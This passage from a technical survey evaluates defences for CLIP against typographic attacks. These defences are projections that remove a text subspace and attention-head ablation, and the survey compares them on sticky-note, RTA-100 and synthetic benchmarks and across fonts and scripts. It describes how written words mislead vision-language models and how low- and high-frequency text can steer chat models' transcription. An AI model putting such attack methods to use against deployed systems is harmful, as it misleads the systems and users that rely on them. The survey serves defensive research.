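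A test on CLIP should use many random subspaces and report how widely the results vary, because a single one may be unrepresentative. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) kept only a few random directions from the representations of a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Sometimes three directions were enough to match the accuracy of the full representation, and sometimes accuracy was far lower. A comparison with subspaces that retain as much of the embeddings' variance as the trained ones would also be useful.

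### A test for meaning

A visual subspace that passed all these tests for letters could still respond to what a word means. *Emergence of Text Semantics in CLIP Image Encoders* (Vennam et al., 2024) reports evidence that CLIP's image embeddings contain a subspace for the meaning of rendered text that is largely independent of the font. It also reports that embeddings of word images preserve relations of meaning almost as well as the text encoder's embeddings do. The reading tests in the 2022 tables can't detect this leakage separately, because they count only exact matches with the written word.

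Synonyms could be used to test whether the visual projection removes a written word's meaning. One could write "couch" on photographs, apply the projection, and check whether the image embeddings move towards the class name "sofa" more than they do when the added word is unrelated and of similar length. The two names share hardly any spelling, so a consistent shift would mean that some of the word's meaning remained after the projection. For preventing typographic attacks, that could matter more than whether a probe can still identify the word's third letter.

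## Which tasks each subspace supports

The matching tests used words that a program had drawn on ImageNet photographs. Materzyńska and colleagues also tried their projections on more practical tasks: naming objects with misleading notes on them, reading words in photographs and generating images. Azuma and Matsui retested the projections on the naming task and reported how much accuracy was lost on ordinary photographs in each dataset.

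### Objects with misleading notes

To test the visual projection against real typographic attacks, Materzyńska and colleagues took 180 photographs of everyday objects with misleading words on sticky notes. The photographs cover 20 objects and eight words. CLIP named the object correctly in 49.4% of them without the projection and in 77.2% with it.

For an accuracy p measured on n independent photographs, the 95% margin of error is about

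1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n)

Treating the photographs as independent gives a margin of error of about 6 points either way for the projection and 7 for CLIP, so a gain of almost 28 points is far too large to be chance. But photographs of the same object are not independent. In the extreme case where a model gets all the photographs of an object right or all of them wrong, the set is equivalent to only 20 independent photographs, and the margin on 77.2% grows to 18 points. The set is large enough to show that the projection helps with such photographs, but too small to rank two defences whose scores differ by a few points.

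Researchers report different sizes for the set. The main text of the 2022 study gives 180 images, while a figure caption and the project page give 200. Westerhoff and colleagues list 180 images of 20 objects, but Azuma and Matsui count 171 images in 19 categories, as do Liu and colleagues. Both of these counts work out to nine images per object, so the smaller version probably lacks one object. Scores from different papers are therefore not exactly comparable.

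Later defences have reached similar or higher scores on these photographs. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) identifies features that respond to text and suppresses them, which raised accuracy from 54% to 79%. Hufe and colleagues switched off attention heads, which raised accuracy from 53.89% to 85.00% in a base-sized model but only from 50.56% to 60.56% in the next larger one. Liu and colleagues report that their defence raised average accuracy across five models from 45.6% to 82.4%, while accuracy on clean photographs from ImageNet-100 fell by one point.

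These studies used other versions of CLIP, and neither Hufe and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues ran the projection, so we can't tell from their scores which method would work best on the same model. But a score near 77% on this set is no longer exceptional, and a defence can reach it with little damage to ordinary recognition.

### The retest by Azuma and Matsui

Azuma and Matsui applied the released visual projection for ViT-B/32 to the outputs of both encoders. They measured clean accuracy on ten standard datasets, then made an attacked copy of each by writing the name of a wrong class on every image. Each name appeared in one of three typefaces and one of eight colors, at a random position.

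For real attacks, they used the sticky-note photographs and 110 similar photographs published with PAINT, a fine-tuning defence from 2022. They also took 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading tags, called RTA-100. The candidate answers included both the objects' names and the words on the tags.

The table compares the projection with unmodified CLIP and two other defences, a learned prefix placed before each class name and the fine-tuned encoder from PAINT. All figures are accuracies in percent.

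| Method | Clean, ten datasets | Synthetic attacks, ten datasets | Sticky notes (171) | PAINT photos (110) | RTA-100 (1,000) | Real attacks, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 61.55 | 34.59 | 43.27 | 50.00 | 47.20 | 46.82 |
| Visual projection | 49.50 | 37.44 | 77.78 | 55.45 | 57.60 | 63.61 |
| Learned prefix | 60.91 | 44.20 | 71.93 | 63.64 | 58.00 | 64.52 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 59.63 | 49.93 | 53.22 | 58.18 | 53.60 | 55.00 |

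On the sticky-note photographs, the projection gained even more than in the original test and beat both alternatives. The average for real attacks rose by almost 17 points, but more than two thirds of that rise comes from this one small set. If every photograph counts equally, accuracy rises by about 13 points, from 46.9% to 60.1%. The gain on the PAINT photographs amounts to six images and could be due to chance. The 10.4-point gain on RTA-100 is the most reliable of the three, because that set is large and varied.

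The results were much worse on the synthetic attacks and the clean datasets. Average accuracy rose by less than 3 points under synthetic attack and fell by 12 points on the clean datasets. The changes varied widely between datasets, as the next table shows.

| Dataset | Clean: CLIP → projection | Attacked: CLIP → projection |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 varied classes) | 62.02 → 54.38 | 39.10 → 44.91 |
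| Caltech101 (varied objects) | 88.64 → 80.53 | 63.97 → 74.73 |
| OxfordPets (breeds of cats and dogs) | 87.35 → 75.01 | 58.95 → 63.61 |
| StanfordCars (car models) | 58.72 → 40.33 | 21.02 → 15.79 |
| Flowers102 (kinds of flower) | 66.32 → 51.86 | 31.32 → 34.95 |
| Food101 (dishes) | 84.14 → 55.01 | 56.27 → 43.41 |
| FGVCAircraft (aircraft types) | 18.99 → 13.23 | 10.83 → 8.28 |
| DTD (textures) | 44.57 → 36.28 | 25.53 → 33.03 |
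| SUN397 (scenes) | 61.74 → 51.06 | 34.02 → 39.52 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 42.98 → 37.32 | 4.86 → 16.22 |

The projection lowers clean accuracy on every dataset. Under attack, it raises accuracy on seven datasets, by 7 points on average, and lowers it on cars, dishes and aircraft. Those three also lose the largest share of their clean accuracy, between 30% and 35%. On Food101, CLIP with the projection is less accurate on clean photographs than unmodified CLIP is on attacked ones.

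The projection still weakens the effect of the writing on all three of those datasets. On Food101, adding words lowers unmodified CLIP's score by 28 points and the visual subspace's by less than 12. But the projection also lowers the score on the images with added words, because it removes so much of what distinguishes one dish from another.

The same contrast probably explains why the projection does much better on real attacks than on synthetic ones. The photographs of real attacks show everyday objects that look very different from each other, so CLIP can still tell them apart after losing some fine detail. Handwriting seems to matter less. Westerhoff and colleagues made copies of their photographs with the same words added digitally instead of by hand. For models with high clean accuracy, the two versions had the same outcome on about 85% of images. In the retest, the gain on synthetic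 attacks was 10.8 points for Caltech101, which also has varied objects. This was almost the same as the gain on real attacks in RTA-100.

### When the gain outweighs the cost

Someone who applies the projection to every image pays the clean cost whenever there is no attack. Suppose that the projection loses c points on clean images and gains g points on attacked ones. It raises overall accuracy only if the share of attacked images is above

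c / (c + g)

This share is 57% for ImageNet (c = 7.64, g = 5.81), 43% for Caltech101, and 81% for the average over all ten datasets. On cars, dishes and aircraft, the projection doesn't help at any share of attacks. Few real collections contain as many misleading labels as these thresholds require, so the projection is a poor default for classification.

A text detector could reduce the cost by sending only images with writing through the projection. That would protect clean photographs of dogs or landscapes, but photographs with helpful writing would still lose accuracy. (An attack on a safety system is a different matter, because a rare error may cost much more than many ordinary ones.)

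The projection changes the image features, so users have to update any they have stored, which Azuma and Matsui consider a disadvantage. But each stored embedding needs only one matrix multiplication, and the encoder doesn't have to process the photographs again. Adapting the method to another encoder takes more work. Azuma and Matsui didn't test the projection on RegionCLIP, an object detector with a fine-tuned CLIP encoder, because they couldn't apply it there directly. A user would have to train a new matrix for that encoder.

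### Why fine-grained classes may suffer most

The retest doesn't explain the losses on cars, dishes and aircraft. The explanations below are hypotheses, and more than one may be true.

The number of dimensions the projection keeps doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to telling similar classes apart, although dropping half of the directions could easily reverse the very small difference in cosine similarity that can separate two similar car models. The evidence comes from few-shot classification, where a system learns each class from a few labelled images. *DEFTS* (2026) projects CLIP's image embeddings onto the subspace spanned by the text embeddings of the class names. For the 101 dishes of Food101, this subspace has at most 101 dimensions, less than half as many as the visual subspace, yet accuracy was higher than with the full embedding. A small subspace can therefore preserve the differences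 between dishes if its directions suit them.

The problem may be which directions the projection keeps, since it was trained on ImageNet's classes. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog but only a few broad types of car and aircraft, so training on it does little to preserve directions that separate one sedan from another. The results for pets fit this explanation. Recognizing pets also requires fine distinctions, but the projection removed only 14% of CLIP's accuracy on them, compared with 31% for cars. Training a new projection on photographs of many car models and dishes would test the idea.

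The projection may also damage the embeddings of the class names. Azuma and Matsui applied it to the text embeddings as well, as the method requires. Names such as "737-300" and "737-400" differ by a single character, and a projection that discards spelling could bring their embeddings much closer together. Unusual names of dishes might depend on spelling for a similar reason. One could check this by replacing each class name's embedding with the average projected embedding of several example photographs. If most of the lost accuracy returned, the damage would be in the name embeddings rather than the photograph embeddings.

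Writing in the clean photographs is a less convincing explanation for the losses, because Food101 had the largest loss and photographs of food seldom name the dish. Ignoring writing could still remove useful clues for cars, which carry badges, and aircraft, which carry airline names.

### Reading words in photographs

Materzyńska and colleagues tested the spelling projection on IIIT5K, a collection of cropped photographs of words. The model had to choose the right word from a list of 1,000 in one task and from all 1,772 different words in the collection in the other. The table gives accuracy in percent for full CLIP and for projections trained with and without the orthogonality penalty.

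| Embedding | Dimensions | Penalty | 1,000 words | 1,772 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CLIP | 512 | – | 69.43 | 63.00 |
| Spelling projection | 128 | yes | 67.67 | 63.20 |
| Spelling projection | 128 | no | 45.56 | 39.23 |
| Spelling projection | 64 | yes | 64.56 | 61.17 |
| Spelling projection | 64 | no | 44.80 | 39.00 |

With 128 dimensions and the penalty, the projection recognizes written words about as well as full CLIP. It scores 1.76 points lower on the shorter list and 0.20 points higher on the longer one, though the 0.20-point difference is too small to be meaningful. With 64 dimensions, it scores 4.87 points lower than full CLIP on the shorter list and 1.83 points lower on the longer one.

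On the rendered word images used for validation, by contrast, the 64-dimensional projection clearly beat full CLIP. The improvement doesn't carry over to photographed words, whose lettering varies much more. Full CLIP may also benefit from clues in a photograph other than individual letters, such as the typical style of a shop sign. Still, the projection keeps most of the information that CLIP uses to recognise photographed words, with an eighth of the dimensions.

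The smaller embedding therefore saves space but doesn't improve reading. At four bytes per number, a full embedding takes 2,048 bytes and a 64-dimensional one takes 256. For 100 million images, that reduces storage from about 205 gigabytes to 26. Someone searching a large collection of cropped signs might accept losing a few points for the smaller index. The IIIT5K result doesn't show how well the search would work on uncropped street scenes, where words are smaller and often appear alongside other writing.

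The spelling subspace is better suited to searching for a given word than to transcription. Even full CLIP gets almost a third of words wrong when choosing from a list of 1,000 that includes the correct one. Unlike dedicated text recognition software, it also can't transcribe a word that isn't on the list.

Leaving out the penalty reduced the accuracy of the 64-dimensional projection by about 10 points on validation images of real words. On IIIT5K, it reduced accuracy by 20 to 24 points, depending on the task and the number of dimensions. Training without the penalty apparently stretches directions that suit rendered words better than photographed ones.

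### Generating images as a test

Materzyńska and colleagues also used each projection to guide an image generator. VQGAN, the generator, turns a grid of codes into a picture. Guided by CLIP, it starts from random codes z and changes them step by step to make the picture fit a text prompt t. With f for CLIP's image encoder, g for its text encoder and G for the generator, the program looks for codes that maximise

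cos(W f(G(z)), W g(t))

For unmodified CLIP, the projection W is left out. When W is included, a change to the picture improves the score only if it affects the directions that W keeps. Generated pictures can therefore show what a subspace still responds to. If drawing the letters of the prompt still raises the score in the visual subspace, the program may draw them.

The researchers used 1,000 real words and 1,000 nonsense strings as prompts and ran the open-source text recognition software EasyOCR on the generated pictures. A picture counted as containing text if the software found a word that covered more than 10% of the picture and shared at least two letters with the prompt. Over all prompts, the share of pictures with text was 25.43 percentage points higher for the spelling projection than for unmodified CLIP, and 54.92 points higher than for the visual projection. The share for the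 visual projection was therefore about 29 points lower than for unmodified CLIP.

Images generated with unmodified CLIP often showed both the object and its name, such as peas alongside the letters of "peas". The visual projection kept the peas and removed the letters, while the spelling projection produced rough but legible lettering. The two projections differed more for real words than for nonsense strings. Materzyńska and colleagues attribute this to nonsense strings having no visual meaning, which leaves the generator only the letters to draw.

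The two-letter rule makes the test lenient. If the shared letters can be in any position, a random five-letter string has about a one-in-three chance of passing when the prompt has six different letters. So the score measures whether a picture contains writing that somewhat resembles the prompt, and is only weak evidence of correct spelling.

The detector can also miss writing that a person would notice. With nonsense prompts, the visual projection still produced text-like textures, though these resembled Asian scripts more than the Latin alphabet. The projection seems to have removed the link between particular letters and their shapes more thoroughly than the general look of writing, which would fit its training on only Latin letters. Azuma and Matsui later ran a similar test with their learned prefix. The pictures no longer spelled out the prompt but still contained nonsense strings.

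A low detection rate doesn't prove that a projection works. Without the orthogonality penalty, the visual projection produced a single red pattern, which contains no text and so would score perfectly on a test that only counts words. The researchers recognised the failure by looking at the pictures. The penalty had a smaller effect on the spelling projection, raising the detection rate by 17.5 percentage points.

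The researchers acknowledge that the spelling projection can't guarantee correct lettering. The test is now more useful for examining a subspace than for making pictures. It shows what the subspace responds to when a program can change the whole image, something a fixed set of photographs can't show.

### Later uses

*ASAP*, the tool for studying AI-generated pictures, is the clearest later application of the visual projection. Its classifier reduces the 256 projected numbers to 16, then traces each of those back to the pixels that influence it most. Users can inspect these regions to find out what makes a fake convincing. According to *ASAP*, textual information in the embedding could lead the tracing to the wrong regions.

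A classifier trained on the full embedding could learn exactly the same function as this one, because the projection and both of the classifier's layers are linear. The projection only rules out solutions that rely on the discarded directions. This can help if writing happens to be more common in the real training photographs than in the fakes, but it can hurt if the fakes contain garbled lettering, because the projection may remove a useful clue.

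A related method corrects for a specific word instead of deleting the same directions from every image. Ospanov, Jalali and Farnia (2024), in *Scendi Score*, developed it to measure how varied a generator's pictures are, apart from the variety in the prompts. Given an image embedding x and the embedding t of a text, the corrected embedding is

x − Γt, with Γ = C_xt C_tt⁻¹

C_xt is the matrix of average products between image and text embeddings, and C_tt is the same for pairs of text embeddings. Γ is the least-squares matrix for predicting image embeddings from their texts, so the formula subtracts that prediction.

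Ospanov and colleagues tried this on images from ten ImageNet classes, each with a random class name written on it. Before the correction, the main clusters grouped the images by the written word. After the researchers corrected the embeddings using texts such as "text reading 'cassette player' on top of image", the clusters followed the objects instead. They illustrate this result with example clusters, so it can't be compared with the accuracies of the visual projection.

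Unlike the visual projection, the correction requires knowing what the writing says, so it is impractical against an attack whose wording is unknown unless text recognition software reads the word first. It is better suited to evaluating image generators or cleaning up a labelled collection, where the words are often known in advance.

Published applications of the spelling projection are harder to find. It could be used to search for images by the words written in them, though dedicated text recognition software already does this well when the letters are legible. Neither subspace is enough alone for searches that combine an object with a word, such as a red door marked "office". A search engine could rank images by a weighted sum of the cosines from the two subspaces, with the weights tuned on example searches. This would be worthwhile only if it gave better results than the full embedding.

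### Choosing a subspace

The table summarises what a user of ViT-B/32 can expect, based on figures from the 2022 study and from Azuma and Matsui's retest. "Points" means percentage points.

| Task | Subspace to use | Expected gain | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming distinct everyday objects with misleading notes | Visual, 256 dimensions | 5 to 35 points on attacked photographs | 6 to 8 points on clean photographs of varied objects |
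| Naming car models, dishes or aircraft types | Neither; keep the full embedding | None, even under attack | 6 to 29 points on clean photographs if the visual projection is used anyway |
| Finding the original of a photograph with added words | Visual, 256 dimensions | About 8 points | Poorer class names if the same index serves for classification |
| Matching rendered words or random strings with text | Spelling, 64 dimensions | 16 to 26 points | Almost all ability to name objects |
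| Finding a known word among cropped photographs | Spelling, 128 or 64 dimensions | An index one quarter or one eighth the size | Up to 2 points with 128 dimensions, 2 to 5 with 64 |
| Generating pictures without the prompt written in them | Visual, 256 dimensions | About 29 points fewer pictures with detected text | Some letter-like texture remains |
| Generating pictures of words | Spelling, 64 dimensions | About 25 points more pictures with detected text | Imperfect spelling and little of the object |
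| Detecting AI-generated pictures | Visual, 256 dimensions | Less reliance on writing in the training pictures | Possible loss of garbled lettering as a clue |
| Searching for an object and a word together | Full embedding, or both subspaces with adjustable weights | Unknown for the combination | Two scores to compute and balance |

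## Whether removing the text subspace works on new fonts, scripts and languages

Materzyńska and colleagues trained their projections on lower-case English words and random Latin letters drawn by a program. Other text can differ in wording, lettering, language or script, and a projection that handles one of these differences may not handle another. For example, a new typeface changes the shapes of the letters but not their order, while a new script replaces the letters.

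| What is new | Tested on the 2022 projections | Tested only on other methods or models | Apparently untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Words absent from training, nonsense strings, wrong class names | Strength of 579 attack words | Projection scores for each attack word |
| Printed lettering | Bold, normal and italic text; photographed words | Scrambled letter shapes, size of the writing | Projection scores for each typeface |
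| Handwriting | English notes on or beside objects | The same words handwritten and printed in the same scenes | Joined-up or hurried handwriting |
| Another language in Latin script | Nothing | Reading by chat models | Removal of the writing from CLIP's embedding |
| Another script | Nothing, apart from a remark about generated pictures | Reading by chat models | Removal of the writing from CLIP's embedding |

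No published test of the projections across languages or scripts appears to exist as of December 2026.

### New words

The training data covered wording thoroughly. About 640,000 examples contained random strings, with lengths spread evenly from three to ten letters, so each letter of the alphabet came first about 25,000 times and tenth about 3,000 times. With so many combinations, the matrices had to learn something about letters in general, as their scores on validation words show.

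The training strings contained no capitals, digits or spaces. Capitals are probably a minor problem, because CLIP's text encoder converts its input to lower case, so "IPOD" and "ipod" have the same text embedding. Longer names and names with digits appeared in Azuma and Matsui's retest, but the published scores don't separate them from the rest.

The sticky-note photographs from 2022 use only eight attack words, so a projection's score on them may depend on which words were chosen. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (Wang, Zhao and Larson, 2025) tested 579 one-word class names, all in yellow and in one font style, on 30,940 photographs that an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 had classified correctly. Some words made the model label fewer than 5% of the photographs as the written class, while others did so for more than 20%. A word also worked better on photographs whose embeddings were already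 close to its text embedding.

In a noticeable share of the errors, the model predicted neither the object nor the written word. Counting only how often it predicts the written word would miss these errors.

### New lettering

Azuma and Matsui's retest used three typefaces, one bold, one normal and one italic, which leaves out most of the lettering on shop fronts and packaging. The typefaces used to train the projections are unknown, so it isn't clear which of the three were absent from training.

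Hufe and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect added text, which they had drawn in only three typefaces, Times New Roman, Georgia and Arial. The classifier detected this artificial lettering but missed real writing, so removing the text subspace may also fail on unfamiliar lettering.

The amount of attention one head in ViT-B paid to the image patches reached an AUC of only 0.887, compared with 1.0 for the classifier, but it did rise for originals with watermarks and copyright tags. Some of the shortfall probably comes from the labels. Originals with watermarks are labeled "no text", so detecting a watermark lowers the AUC.

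The same problem could arise if a projection picks out features peculiar to the drawing program, such as very sharp edges. The results on handwritten notes and photographed words rule out the extreme case, in which a projection responds only to those features. A projection could still rely on them partly, because the spelling projection's clear advantage over CLIP on drawn words disappeared on photographed ones.

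Pairing real photographs with copies that have the writing painted out would avoid the need for a drawing program, although the editing may leave traces. Steinberg and Gal's directions come from such pairs, and they also reduced chat models' reading of artistic lettering.

Liu and colleagues offer some evidence that CLIP processes different lettering in the same attention heads. They added a strip to the edge of each image and filled it with real words, scrambled letter shapes, a texture or a solid color, or left it blank. They then ranked the heads by how strongly their features depended on the strip. The rankings for scrambled letters and real words agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.978 in ViT-B/16 and 0.794 in ViT-H/14.

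The ranking from scrambled letters also predicted which heads to suppress at least as well as the ranking from real words did. Its correlation with the object accuracy recovered by suppressing each head was 0.622 in ViT-B/16 and 0.385 in ViT-H/14, compared with 0.569 and 0.350 for real words. The heads apparently respond to the look of writing rather than its meaning. If so, they should still respond to new words and ordinary new fonts, as Liu and colleagues conclude. The features these researchers found in such heads also respond to book covers, product labels and engraved plaques.

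The lower of the two rank correlations, 0.794 for ViT-H/14, is better evidence that the heads respond to writing. In that model, rankings from strips without letters correlated with the recovered accuracy at no more than 0.175. In ViT-B/16, rankings from solid and blank strips correlated at about 0.55, almost as well as rankings from real words, so some of those heads may simply respond to borders.

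The test also supports defences that suppress heads more than projections. Suppressing a head blocks everything that head would have added to the embedding, whichever word is in the image, but a projection deletes only a fixed set of directions, and a new word or typeface may be encoded in others. Liu and colleagues state that their evaluation doesn't cover extreme warping, handwriting or very low contrast.

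Comparisons between typefaces must also control for size. Westerhoff and colleagues found that accuracy across their 99 models fell as the note filled more of the picture. Figures in *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) imply that in JinaCLIP, another model with a shared space for images and text, the cosine similarity between a rendered text and the same string rises from about 0.20 at a font size of 6 pixels to 0.41 at 28 pixels.

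The size of the input picture can determine which text a model reads. For *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026), İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues made 300 pictures in which sharp outlines spell one English phrase and soft shading behind them spells another. People could read both phrases in 96% of the pictures. Six recent chat models, asked to transcribe all the text, read the outlined phrase in 80% to 99% of cases and never the whole shaded one. When the researchers shrank the pictures to 64 × 64 pixels, the outlines vanished and the models read the shaded phrase at least 93% of the time. The study tested chat models on a single font, so the evidence is indirect. But CLIP ViT-B/32 shrinks its input to 224 × 224 pixels, so a test of unusual lettering should check what remains legible at that size.

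### Handwriting

After new words, handwriting is the best-tested kind of unfamiliar text. The visual projection raised accuracy on all three sets of real handwritten attacks in Azuma and Matsui's retest. These results don't show whether handwriting is harder to remove than print, because the printed attacks were on different photographs.

The photographs by Westerhoff and colleagues would allow a direct comparison between handwriting and print. Nine people took them with different phones, and the handwriting varies. The printed version puts the same words on the same notes in one font, Roboto. For OpenAI's ViT-B/32, the model for which the 2022 projections were made, accuracy was 96.47% with the writing covered, 60.81% with handwriting and 33.59% with print. Across models with high clean accuracy, an average of 154 photographs had a successful printed attack but a failed handwritten one,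 and the reverse happened on 18.

Handwritten text is thus a weaker attack than the drawn text used to train the projection. A weaker attack may be easier to counter, but handwriting could also move the embedding in directions that the training did not cover. Running the released projection on both versions would show which effect matters more, but nobody appears to have done this.

Liu and colleagues' caveat about handwriting is a little surprising, because their defence worked well on the handwritten sticky notes in their own tests. The caveat makes most sense for handwriting that looks very unlike print, such as joined-up or hurried writing.

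### Another language in the same alphabet

The Spanish word for window, "ventana", has seven letters, all in the English alphabet, so the training program could have produced it as a nonsense string. The projection therefore probably removes its spelling as thoroughly as that of an English word. It is less certain how well the projection works on letters such as "ñ" and "ł", or on the long compounds common in German and Finnish.

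Writing "ventana" on a photograph of a dog can pull the image towards the class "window" only if the image encoder connects the Spanish word with windows. If it doesn't, the attack is weak even without the projection, and good accuracy after the projection doesn't show that the projection worked. The word is still likely to cause some errors, since Lemesle and colleagues found that even invented words changed more than a quarter of CLIP's labels.

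The same spelling can also have different meanings in different languages. "Pan" is Spanish for bread, but a model trained mostly on English will probably associate it with cookware. "Radio" is the same word in both languages, so testing it would show nothing new.

If the class names are in Spanish too, a multilingual text encoder could match the written word with the class name by its letters alone, as CLIP does in English. Westerhoff and colleagues tested several multilingual models, but only with English attack words, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of three of these models and of similar models trained mainly on English. SigLIP is a CLIP-type model with a different training loss.

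| Model | Training text | Writing covered | Handwritten | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | English | 98.45 | 74.68 | 56.16 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 with XLM-RoBERTa | Multilingual | 98.62 | 76.83 | 59.00 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | English | 99.22 | 62.96 | 47.63 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 with XLM-RoBERTa | Multilingual | 99.22 | 63.74 | 47.89 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Mainly English | 99.31 | 80.96 | 75.97 |
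| SigLIP ViT-B/16, international version | Multilingual | 99.40 | 89.66 | 85.70 |

The OpenCLIP models with a multilingual text encoder are only slightly more resistant to attacks written in English. The multilingual SigLIP model is about nine points more accurate than its counterpart on both kinds of writing. It may have learned to read English less well because its training covered many languages, though other differences in training could also explain the gap. These figures don't predict how the models would respond to a Spanish or Polish sign. The released projections won't work on these models, because each encoder needs its own matrix.

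### Another script

Training did not push the projections to keep or drop directions that only Arabic or Chinese writing uses. If those directions were unrelated to the training data, the 256-dimensional visual subspace would keep about half of their squared length, as a random subspace of that size does on average. The visual projection could still remove directions that represent writing in general along with those for Latin letters. Most likely, the embedding would show less clearly that an image contains Chinese writing but keep much of what distinguishes one Chinese word from another.

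If removing the text subspace misses words in non-Latin scripts, this may do little harm in the original CLIP, since *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports no link between those words and their meanings. It would be a more serious problem in a multilingual model that can read Chinese.

The nearest evidence comes from chat models. *Centurio* (2025) tests them on synthetic charts with labels in many languages. Some tasks require reading a label, and others require judging, for example, whether the bar with a given label is the largest. Models without special training in reading did well in English and other Latin-script languages but performed close to chance in other scripts. Adding synthetic images of text in many languages helped a lot, and didn't reduce performance in English even when English made up only 1% of the training data.

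Learning to ignore writing may have similar limits to learning to read it, although the tasks differ. If so, a projection trained on Latin letters would extend to Spanish more easily than to Russian, and the obvious fix would be to add Cyrillic strings to the training data.

The only observation about other scripts in the 2022 study is that the texture in pictures generated with the visual projection looked more like Asian scripts than the Latin alphabet. The projection may have removed the directions for Latin letters and kept those for other scripts, but several other explanations fit equally well.

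The prompts were English words and random Latin strings, so none of them asked for Asian writing. The researchers don't say which scripts they had in mind, although Chinese, Thai and Hindi writing look very different from one another. They also don't report that anyone who reads these languages recognised a character. Dense strokes that don't form Latin letters can easily look like an unfamiliar script to someone who can't read it. The image generator may produce such strokes whenever the score rewards the look of writing but not particular letters. The text recognition software couldn't show whether the characters belonged to a real script, because only words that shared letters with the Latin prompt counted.

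A fairer test would mix pictures made with full CLIP, the visual projection and random subspaces, and ask readers of several scripts to mark any characters they recognise. A positive result would show only that pictures made with the subspace can contain such characters, not whether the projection stops a Chinese sign in a photograph from affecting CLIP's embedding of it.

### A grid of fonts, scripts and languages

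A direct test could start with 2,000 photographs without writing, 20 from each of 100 everyday classes. Each photograph would have the name of one wrong class added to it, translated into every language tested. A photograph of a dog might be marked "window" in English, "ventana" in Spanish and "prozor" in Serbian. Native speakers should check the translations and exclude words that look the same as an English word.

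| Language | Script | Sans-serif font | Serif font | Handwriting-style font |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 2,000 images | 2,000 images | 2,000 images |
| Spanish | Latin | 2,000 images | 2,000 images | 2,000 images |
| Serbian | Latin | 2,000 images | 2,000 images | 2,000 images |
| Serbian | Cyrillic | 2,000 images | 2,000 images | 2,000 images |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 2,000 images | 2,000 images | 2,000 images |
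| Chinese | Chinese characters | 2,000 images | 2,000 images | 2,000 images |

Serbian is useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. "Prozor" and "прозор" are the same word, so a difference between those two rows comes from the script, not the language.

The writing should sit on a plain band of the same size and position in every version of a photograph. Two further sets, one with an empty band and one with no band, would show how much accuracy falls because the band hides part of the object. With these sets, the total is 40,000 images. The letters must be large enough for a Chinese character to remain legible at 224 × 224 pixels. To test new typefaces properly, researchers would also have to train a new projection on known fonts that don't appear in the grid. Real handwriting would need a separate, smaller set.

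Each cell needs separate scores for reading and for attack. To score reading, researchers could train a linear probe on half of the photographs to identify which of the 100 words is in the image, test it on the other half, then swap the halves. The probe works in any script and doesn't depend on the text encoder. To score attack, they would use English class names and record how often the model names the object and how often it names the written word. They should repeat this test on multilingual models with class names in the language of the writing. They should calculate every score for full CLIP, for the visual projection and for random subspaces of the same size.

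Using the same photographs throughout reduces the number needed. Let d be the difference in accuracy to detect, and q the share of photographs on which the two conditions give different outcomes, one right and one wrong. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of photographs is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² q / d²

With d = 0.05, this gives about 470 photographs if q is 0.15 and 940 if q is 0.30. Westerhoff and colleagues found a value close to 0.15 between handwriting and print. A projection could easily change more outcomes than that, so 0.30 is safer for comparing the projection with full CLIP in one cell.

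Testing whether the projection helps less in Cyrillic than in Latin script requires comparing two gains. If the changes in the two cells are unrelated, this doubles the number of photographs needed to about 1,900, so the grid uses 2,000. If each cell had separate photographs, even simply comparing two accuracies near 50% would take about 1,570 photographs per cell.

The formula treats photographs as independent, but photographs of the same class tend to succeed or fail together. Researchers should therefore calculate margins of error by resampling whole classes. If the margins are too wide, adding classes will help more than adding photographs of the same ones. Researchers should also choose a few comparisons in advance, such as Spanish with English and Serbian in Cyrillic with Serbian in Latin script, because testing every pair of cells would produce false positives.

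How to interpret the attack score depends on the reading score. If the probe can't identify Hindi words in full CLIP, we learn little from that row about whether the projection removes Hindi writing. If the probe can identify Serbian words in both Latin and Cyrillic script in full CLIP, but only the Cyrillic ones after the projection, the removal has failed to transfer to the new script. If the Cyrillic words don't affect the object labels before or after the projection, that failure would matter for privacy or search but not for typographic attacks.

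## Removing the text signal inside the image encoder instead of at its output

If a written word and the object it names have the same effect on the finished embedding, a projection can't remove the word's effect without also removing the object's. Inside the encoder, the two effects may come from different attention heads. Since 2023, researchers have identified heads that mainly carry information about text and tried switching them off so that their output doesn't reach the embedding.

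### The embedding as a sum over heads

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used the fact that each layer of a vision transformer adds its output to what is already there. The final state of the class token is therefore a sum, and so is the embedding:

embedding = P z₀ + Σₗ P aₗ + Σₗ P mₗ

P is the final matrix, z₀ is the class token's starting value, and aₗ and mₗ are what the attention step and the feed-forward block of layer l add to the class token. (The full version also accounts for a rescaling step before P.) Each attention step is in turn a sum over heads. Head h in layer l contributes

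cₗₕ = P Σᵢ αᵢ W zᵢ

where zᵢ is the vector of patch i, αᵢ is the attention the class token pays to it, and W is the head's own matrix.

Suppose an apple labelled "iPod" has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), where the first axis represents fruit and the second represents devices. One attention head contributes (0.6, 0) because of the apple's shape, and another contributes (0, 0.8) because of the word. A projection applied to the embedding can't remove the 0.8 without also removing the device component from photographs of real iPods. Switching off the second head leaves (0.6, 0), and a photograph of a real iPod still gets its device component from the first head. This works only if different heads handle words and objects.

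To find out which parts of the sum matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced a component's contribution with its average over many images, which removes the image-specific information in that contribution. Doing this to all the feed-forward blocks at once lowered the ImageNet accuracy of ViT-L/14 only from 75.25% to 74.12%. They could also replace all but the last four attention layers with little loss. The earlier layers add little to the embedding directly, but the late heads still use their output.

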